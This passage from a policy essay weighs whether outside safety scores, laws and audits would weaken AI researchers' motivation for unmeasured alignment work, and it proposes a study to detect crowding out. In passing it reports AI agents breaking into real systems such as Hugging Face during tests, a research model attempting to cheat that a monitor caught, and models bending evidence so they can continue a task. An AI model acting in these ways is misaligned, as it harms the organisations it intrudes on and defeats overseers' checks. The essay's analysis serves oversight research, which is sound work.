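The first premise therefore seems right, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. But work on scored problems can also help with unscored ones. Until the incidents, Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning, its term for a model interpreting evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. When it tested older models, seven of them averaged between 4.5 and 5.9 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. The behaviour had declined although no one had targeted it, which corresponds to a negative γ in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

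Motivated staff also missed much of what the tests missed, and scores can't crowd out work that nobody was doing. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident known at the time went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards. In some other cases, automated checks did better than people, who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

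### What is known about motives

There seems to be no published study of why alignment researchers do their unmeasured work. The nearest evidence concerns responsible AI, a neighbouring field that includes fairness, transparency and privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. Until about 2022, the work depended mostly on individual advocates, who tested for bias on their own initiative and sometimes found it by chance. Documentation was often missing. Companies have since created specialist roles and routine procedures. Good documentation now counts towards some people's performance indicators, which encourages them to keep up a laborious task.

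This is mixed evidence for the second premise. Self-motivated people started the work when companies rarely rewarded it, but they didn't keep much of it going. The indicators seem to have increased the amount of work, although practitioners worry that documentation could become a compliance exercise. Most of the studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so they can't show whether the early advocates care less now that companies count some of the work.

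Surveys of staff at the leading AI developers may eventually help. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies. It asks about concerns that people could raise and what stops them, and AIWI has promised a report. Any answers will be self-reported by people who chose to take part. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a 2024 government-commissioned report that found serious worries among such staff, but worrying about safety isn't the same as doing unrewarded work on it.

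Selection occurs when people leave AI companies because they are worried about the risks, and some lose money by leaving. For example, Jacob Coxon, who did research on training AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that staff there understand the risks but are locked in a race. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Giving up those shares is better evidence of his motives than his statements. But he still holds OpenAI shares from his previous job, and he gained a public name from his post, which drew more than 115 million views. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors.

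Two colleagues who stayed agreed publicly with parts of what he wrote. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior staff are, the more concerned they are. These are self-reports, but they suggest a motive that Frey's theory doesn't fit well. Someone who thinks her work might help prevent a catastrophe probably won't stop caring because a target feels controlling, but she might if the target convinced her that the company would ignore her findings.

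In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. Some staff are presumably in jobs far from research, so the shares among researchers may be higher. But signing put few people at odds with their employer, since Anthropic's chief executive signed and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It may also have made signatories look responsible.

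Another 2026 letter went more against its signatories' interests. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, hundreds of employees at the two companies called for limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The letter was about the uses of AI rather than alignment, but it is some evidence that staff will oppose profitable business on ethical grounds.

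AIWI says that anonymous reporting through journalists has far outpaced public disclosure over the past year. Anonymous sources can't be seeking public credit, so the only image motive from Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model that could apply to them is self-image. They may be acting on a grudge rather than conscience, though, and someone who would leak a serious concern wouldn't necessarily spend two days investigating an odd transcript.

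### Reputation, useful products and management orders

Companies also have business reasons to do alignment work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, and considered how far reputation, regulation and more useful products would encourage each type. The largest group, 39% of the papers, dealt with better ways to use human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Only 1% involved building misaligned models to study them, and none focused on safety among several interacting AI systems. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to do either.

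The pattern fits the business explanation, but Delaney and colleagues didn't test that explanation against staff motives. They left out values because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of topics. Their count also omits unpublished research, and there seems to be no comparable later count. Anthropic's study of a model trained on flawed tasks is the kind of research they expected companies to neglect. Anthropic's staff may have done it out of curiosity or duty, but by the time the company published the results, its own incidents had also given it a strong business reason to understand the problem.

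Managers can order safety work, and employees could do it without caring much about safety. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. In April the company also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and asked the people responsible for the tasks to test and fix them. More than 10% had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack on Hugging Face by his company's agents had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

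Managers can only order work on problems they have thought of. Anthropic wrote that its effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the four incidents happened.

The second premise is therefore plausible in a narrower form. Once managers know about a problem, their orders and the company's business interests can sustain a lot of work on it, including some that no metric covers. Professional motivation probably matters most earlier, when somebody has to notice the problem or keep raising a doubt that colleagues don't share. The public evidence suggests that some staff have this motivation, but it doesn't show how much of the unmeasured work depends on it.

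### Shares and the competition for staff

Any safety score would operate alongside large financial incentives that already exist. Nolan reports that Anthropic is preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI is reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher holds $5 million in shares and that her objection would delay a release and lower the company's value by 0.5%. Objecting would cost her, and each colleague with the same holding, $25,000 on paper, much as miners' injury reports lost everyone a bonus.

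On Frey's theory, a safety score could do little further damage if share wealth had already crowded out AI staff's intrinsic motivation. But shares don't seem especially controlling, since they don't prescribe tasks and nobody inspects the holder's work. They may draw effort towards growth without changing how much people care about safety. Shares also give people a reason to prevent disasters, which could destroy much of a company's value. However, the risk of a rare disaster barely affects that value until the disaster happens, whereas a successful release can raise it immediately.

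Competition for staff may also protect safety work. Delaney and colleagues think companies with a better reputation for safety probably attract the best talent more easily. That incentive depends on some talented people caring about safety, so what looks like a company's concern for its reputation can result from staff motivation. The incentive would weaken if skilled researchers became easier to replace. Bénabou and Tirole's *Bonus Culture* would predict that competition also draws effort away from unmeasured work, but its mechanism relies on pay for individual results, whereas the value of employees' shares depends on the whole company.

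### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems now do some alignment work themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed ways of training a model to behave better, and tested them on ten kinds of failure, one at a time. Anthropic measured how much of the "safety gap" each method closed, meaning the distance between a model's starting score and a perfect one. For example, raising a score from 60 to 94 out of 100 would close 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals by six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals, so Anthropic treats the result more as evidence that Claude can find methods for humans to refine than as a direct comparison.

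The experiment covered only what benchmarks could measure, and Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Claude mostly improved on known methods, and 98% of its proposals on sycophancy used one published technique. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

If such systems take over the scored work, human motivation might matter less there, and researchers would have more time for odd transcripts, which would reduce effort diversion. But people still chose the ten failures, kept some benchmarks hidden from Claude and decided that its work needed monitoring. These few people's motivation would matter more, especially if companies reduced their safety teams.

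Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each researcher who comes across an oddity has a 5% chance of following it up. If 40 researchers come across it independently, the chance that at least one follows it up is 87%. With four researchers, it is 19%. If scoring halves each person's chance, the figure for 40 researchers falls by about a quarter, to 64%, and the figure for four falls by about half, to 10%.

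Automation also lets each person examine far more. After the incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. But Anthropic was looking for a problem it already knew it had, and it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

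## Whether AI safety scores are likely to weaken safety motivation

A safety score can weaken a researcher's motivation only if it reaches her in some form. Most scores AI companies face in late 2026 rate the company as a whole, and the consequences of a good or bad score vary a lot.

### How outsiders judge AI companies

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most detailed requirements. Its safety chapter is for companies with the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies. Signatories commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks, the Act's term for severe dangers specific to the most capable models, and to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The English text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

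Measure 8.3 of the chapter is about culture. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff.
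2. The company allows "clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk".
3. The incentives and independence of staff who assess and reduce risks discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage "an unbiased assessment".
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff "are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
5. Internal reporting channels "are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately".
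6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate "in any form" against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

The measure has no weights or pass marks, and it lists its seven examples with "and/or", so a company need not show all of them. It is closer to the nuclear advisory group's questions for self-examination than to a score. But a company or regulator could easily turn some of the indicators into numbers, such as the share of staff who feel comfortable raising concerns.

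US states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Because the law holds companies to their own promises, it gives them a reason to promise less. New York and Illinois have passed laws too. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Wiblin criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that would override most of these laws. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

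On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agree to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the president called the approach "self-policing". The accord doesn't set a common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

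The earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 had no monitoring either. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies using only public evidence. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, though some of them may have protected the weights without saying so publicly.

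Auditors could examine more than companies' published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts review companies' non-public records and interview their staff, and that audits cover safety culture. OpenAI has begun something similar. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, partly to investigate whether models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards.

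Outsiders also rate companies without being asked to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts decides the grades. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

| Form of judgement | What it judges | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk management, including culture | An easier way to show compliance with the AI Act |
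| California's SB 53 | Whether a company keeps to its own framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Controls that each company designs | Reputation |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Specific claims about models and safeguards | A published report |
| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators, mostly from public evidence | Reputation |

### Scoring a culture from documents

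*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, including risk culture. Eight companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for a framework that describes safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic got 50% for requiring regular training in information security. xAI also got 50%, partly for stating that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI.

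xAI also scored 75% for "speak-up culture", because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for governance and accountability, a part of its index that includes the company's reporting culture and record on whistleblowing, and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two ratings used different evidence from different dates. Still, a company can apparently do well on paper without convincing outside experts, and could probably raise its paper score in an afternoon by adding a paragraph about drills.

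Such a score is unlikely to affect the motivation of someone who works at the company. She already knows whether people there listen to bad news, so she would probably not feel controlled by the score or learn anything from it.

Some criteria reward the kind of work that scoring might crowd out. One criterion in the study of frameworks is whether companies commit to looking for previously unknown risks, and nine of the 12 scored zero on it. OpenAI's first framework had a workstream for identifying new kinds of risk, but the later version has no comparable commitment. If a poor rating embarrassed a company into restoring such a commitment, a researcher there could get paid time to read odd transcripts.

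### From the company's score to the researcher

A company's score becomes an incentive for a researcher only if executives care about it and pass it down through targets, performance reviews, bonuses or staffing. It is unclear how much they care about ratings that have no legal force. Meta was the only company whose overall grade in the AI Safety Index improved between winter 2025 and summer 2026, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Companies may be ignoring the index, or they may have responded to it but the panel's expectations rose faster.

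Cybersecurity offers the clearest example of how an outside judgement of a company's culture can affect its employees' performance reviews. A US government board reviewed attacks on Microsoft and judged its security culture "inadequate", according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024). Microsoft then tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security milestones. It also gave every employee a "Security Core Priority" that counts in performance reviews, as Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports. However, the board's verdict was not a numerical score.

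In a memo quoted in Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo*, Microsoft's head of personnel told staff not to treat the change as a "check-the-box compliance exercise" and warned that failing to be proactive could affect promotions and pay rises. The company hadn't explained exactly how the change would affect pay, according to Personnel Today's *Microsoft links security to employee performance reviews*. This vagueness could soften the incentive, or make it more personal by leaving more to each manager's judgement. Microsoft has said that 50,000 employees took part in its security training, but attendance figures don't show whether they now look for weaknesses without being asked.

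No AI developer is publicly known to tie researchers' pay to an AI safety score, but this is weak evidence that none does, since private companies rarely publish how they set bonuses. Pearl Meyer's *AI in Incentive Plans* reviewed about 2,500 annual shareholder filings from 2026 and found 58 listed companies that included AI in executive pay, mainly to encourage AI use, efficiency or business results rather than safety. One industrial company replaced the environmental and social part of its bonus plan with a measure of AI adoption.

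Scores can also affect researchers through staffing, even if no one's pay changes. Measure 8.2 of the EU Code commits signatories to giving people who manage systemic risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company might meet this commitment by hiring more people, or by moving researchers from open-ended work to documentation. Moving them would be effort diversion, and they may still care about safety as much as before.

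Premise 3, that outside scoring acts as an incentive for individual researchers, is therefore possible but mostly unproven. Scoring probably creates extra work for many of them and affects the pay or promotion of fewer.

### Control, distrust and feedback

If a score does reach a researcher, its effect probably depends on who delivers it. Barkema's study of managers and the laboratory results on impersonal rules suggest that the EU Code, state laws and the AI Safety Index are among the least threatening forms of control, because they apply to whole companies and come from people who have never met the researcher.

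A bad grade for the company is also probably less discouraging than the negative feedback in the experiments on rewards, because that feedback was about the person's own performance. The framework scores, which have a median of 18%, measure what executives have been willing to promise. A researcher who has spent a year asking for a risk committee may be pleased to see her company score zero for not having one.

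Her manager's use of the score poses a greater risk to motivation. Both Frey's theory and Bénabou and Tirole's would predict a loss if the manager ranked team members by how many of the twelve tests each had improved.

Safety staff may have learned more about whether their company trusts them from OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, two days after the accord, than from a score. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), says one of the three had been a contact for an independent evaluator that was investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this, and one says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wiblin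 calls the reasons for the firings weak, as the researchers report them, but also mentions reporting that the firings came out of a leak investigation.

Koch and Wiblin both campaign for more outside pressure on AI companies, and OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. But colleagues also have to draw conclusions without that evidence. Some may decide that talking to evaluators is risky, which would keep them quiet without making them care less. Others may conclude that the company doesn't want what they have to offer, which is closer to crowding out. It would be hard to blame scoring for either reaction. If anything, a rating that counted such firings against a company would give it more reason to avoid them.

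The EU Code might not protect someone in this position even at a company that had signed it. Its example of non-retaliation covers people who publish information or give it to the authorities, and a private conversation with an outside evaluator is arguably neither. Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects confidential information, but a researcher with an awkward concern might reasonably doubt that mentioning it to Apollo would achieve much.

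### The case that scoring strengthens motivation

A rule can help a conscientious researcher who is losing arguments with people who want to release a model, a situation that people who worry about crowding out tend to overlook. If her company has promised in a published framework to test some safeguard, she no longer has to persuade a product manager that the test matters. She can point out that skipping it would break the law. California's $1 million fine is trivial for companies that hope to be worth more than $1 trillion, so her leverage would come mostly from the publicity and from lawyers' dislike of violations.

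The EU Code also strengthens the position of safety staff inside the company. A company can meet Measure 8.1 by making a senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, as long as that executive does not also run research or product development. Frey would probably call a rule like this supportive. It resembles the regulation in Besley and Ghatak's model that makes a firm adopt a mission its motivated workers value, which sustains their motivation.

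Scoring could also persuade staff that their effort isn't wasted. Someone who expects a competitor to release a dangerous model anyway has less reason to spend two days on an odd transcript. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach danger limits, in some cases citing what competitors do. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. A rule that bound all the companies would remove this reason for weakening pledges, much as the cap on bonuses in *Bonus Culture* frees banks from having to outbid one another.

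Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show with a model how rules can help the companies they bind. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and brings its safety to β₀. A specialist company then adapts the system for some use, such as medical screening, and brings its safety to β₁. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. Their profits are

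δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² for the developer and (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)² for the specialist,

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share, and c₀ and c₁ determine how costly safety work is for each company. In the full model the companies bargain over δ. The example below fixes it at one half, with invented values of r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
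|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no rule, each company pays for its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. A weak rule for the specialist alone makes things worse, because the developer knows the specialist must reach 0.9 regardless, so it does nothing and lets the specialist pay. Rules for both companies raise safety and both profits, because each company can count on the other's effort.

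The model doesn't include rival AI developers, so it doesn't show that rules would end a race between them. But its first lesson may apply within a single company. If a safety score applies only to the team that tests finished AI models, the teams that train them may leave safety to the testers. The training teams would then do less unscored safety work without caring any less about safety, and an observer could easily mistake this for crowding out.

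The record of voluntary arrangements is also a reason for scoring. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Koch lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents gained access to a German-language wiki, an Australian health insurance site and US government websites. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had reported the breach, and it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. If professional motivation were enough to keep companies careful and open, these incidents should have been rarer or come to light sooner.

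This argument has two problems. Some legal duties already existed in Europe and California, so 2026 was not a test of voluntary arrangements alone. The existing scores also gave no warning of the incidents. In the month when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to early June.

The case for crowding in is about as untested as the case for crowding out. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety staff at AI companies become more committed when a law strengthens their position. But crowding in depends on fewer assumptions. A rule can immediately help a motivated researcher win an argument, whereas crowding out requires the score to reach her, feel like control or bad news, and then weaken her interest in unscored work.

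### Weighing the loss against the gain

Premise 5 compares faults that scored tests can catch with faults that only a curious person would notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scoring raises the share of the first kind that a company catches from 60% to 90%, but lost motivation lowers the share of the second kind from 30% to 20%. If q is the share of all potential harm that comes from the second kind, scoring prevents 0.3(1 − q) of the harm and lets through an extra 0.1q. Scoring therefore makes things worse only if q is above 0.75, meaning that more than three-quarters of the potential harm comes from faults that only a curious person would notice. If lost motivation lowers the share caught to 10% instead of 20%, the threshold drops to 60%.

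The gain is probably large at present because companies are starting from a low level. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But those scores rate commitments, while the gain in the example comes from better testing.

The value of q is harder to guess and may well be high. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment its Claude models showed when they got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. As companies fix the faults they test for, a larger share of the remaining harm will come from faults they don't test for. Scoring might then be clearly worthwhile in its first years and more doubtful later, even if its effect on motivation never changed.

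### Automated compliance

AI systems can already run many tests and write much of the documentation that regulators want. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a model's settings, and periodic human reviews for things that change slowly, such as safety culture. If the scored work took almost none of a researcher's time, it couldn't displace her other work.

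Bénabou and Tirole's model illustrates how much this would help. In the earlier example, with γ at 0.5, a high bonus rate and weaker motivation together reduced unmeasured effort to 0.13. If automation cut γ to 0, unmeasured effort would rise to 0.8. With full motivation it would be 1.0, so the remaining shortfall of 0.2 comes from crowding out, which automation would not reverse. Automation would still make crowding out easier to see, because the company could no longer blame a lack of time for the shortfall.

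In practice γ may not fall to 0. When tests become easier to run, managers and regulators may ask for more of them, and someone has to check the results and explain the failures. Automation could also remove chances for people to notice things. The researcher with the odd transcript was reading transcripts for another purpose. If software read them all, she might never come across an oddity, even if she had the time and inclination to investigate one.

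Automated monitoring could also affect motivation directly if it tracked people as well as models. Recording how many transcripts a researcher had opened would be similar to the way British practices used computer templates to check on their clinicians. Unlike monitoring a model's behaviour, it could lead her to think that her employer doesn't trust her.

### Design features

The evidence most clearly supports scoring companies rather than individual researchers. A regulator can score a company without assessing each researcher's contribution, and managers can use the score to decide what the company should fix. The more often the score appears in individual reviews, the closer the system comes to the personal control that seems to do the most harm.

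Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate scored work from open-ended work also looks sound, but a fixed salary for the open-ended group would not be enough if its members also held shares. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, proposes one answer in its title. A commenter objected that companies may pay in shares because they lack cash, but that matters less for companies large enough to raise billions. A higher cash salary also wouldn't require anyone to measure the evaluators' work.

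Scores should reward companies for finding and reporting problems, since miners hid injuries when their bonuses depended on having none. The EU Code does fairly well here, because under it reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing and an active reporting channel counts as a sign of health. But counting reports would encourage companies to file trivial ones, so a regulator would have to look at what companies did about the problems they reported.

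Anonymous staff surveys, which the Code includes among its examples, are one of the few ways to learn about a company's culture from the people in it. But they are riskier than they appear, because if a good result helps the company legally, staff who own shares have a reason to answer favourably. An outside body could remove most of that reason by running the survey and publishing only industry-wide results, although regulators would then learn less about each company.

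Several other ideas are plausible but untested in AI companies, including unexpected awards for unrequested discoveries. Written assessments such as Apollo's could give researchers more useful feedback than a letter grade, and informative praise raised motivation in experiments. But researchers may find being questioned by six outsiders for four months more intrusive than a grade. Involving safety staff in designing the scores might also help. Much of the medical profession supported the QOF's designers, but there is no comparison scheme without that support, so it is unclear how much difference it made.

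### A study that could detect crowding out

The comparison has to be between teams in the same company that face different incentives. Comparing companies would not work, because only 5 to 15 were expected to fall under the EU's strictest duties, and they choose for themselves whether to sign the Code.

A workable design would give every team the same scored tests and the same protected afternoon for unscored work. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would have their results included in individual performance reviews, and the others would get theirs only as feedback. After a year, the company would drop the results from all reviews and keep observing every team for another year.

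The difficult part of the study would be measuring safety work that the tests don't cover. The researchers could plant a few harmless oddities in the transcripts that staff normally read, such as a model becoming evasive about deadlines, and record who looks into them during the protected time. Staff would agree beforehand that this might happen. Managers must never see anyone's results, or the planted oddities would become a thirteenth test. The number would also have to stay small, or staff might ignore real oddities, assuming they were planted.

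| Effect of including scores in reviews | Follow-up of planted oddities while scores count | Follow-up after scores stop counting |
|---|---|---|
| Effort diversion only | Unchanged in protected time, lower at other times | Recovers at other times |
| Crowding out | Lower even in protected time | Recovers slowly or not at all |
| Selection | Unchanged for people who stay, lower for the team | Stays lower until hiring changes |
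| Crowding in | Higher in protected time | May stay higher |

Before and during the study, staff would also answer an anonymous survey about whether the scoring feels controlling or supportive. Asking this before anyone knows the results would avoid the circular reasoning that weakens some tests of Frey's theory. Departure records would show whether the people who had followed up on the most oddities were the most likely to leave.

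The number of people is the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the follow-up rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

observations. If staff normally follow up 20% of oddities and scoring halves that, n is 196, or 49 researchers per group with four planted oddities each. But the same person tends to act similarly each time, so repeated observations of her add less information. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the study needs about 80 researchers per group. To detect a smaller fall, from 20% to 15%, it would need about 360 per group, probably more than most companies have working on alignment. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals pushes all of these numbers up.

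A single company could therefore detect only a large effect. Detecting a smaller one would require several companies to run the same study and pool their data. Outside auditors would be well placed to coordinate this, since the proposal by Brundage and colleagues already gives them access to staff. The auditors would need to be free to publish the results, whatever they were.

Studying Microsoft could be an easier first step. The company presumably has records of the security weaknesses that employees reported voluntarily before and after security became part of their performance reviews. A rise in reports would fit crowding in, but employees might also have reported more to impress their managers. The most informative records would come from staff who had little to gain from a good review, such as those who had already given notice.
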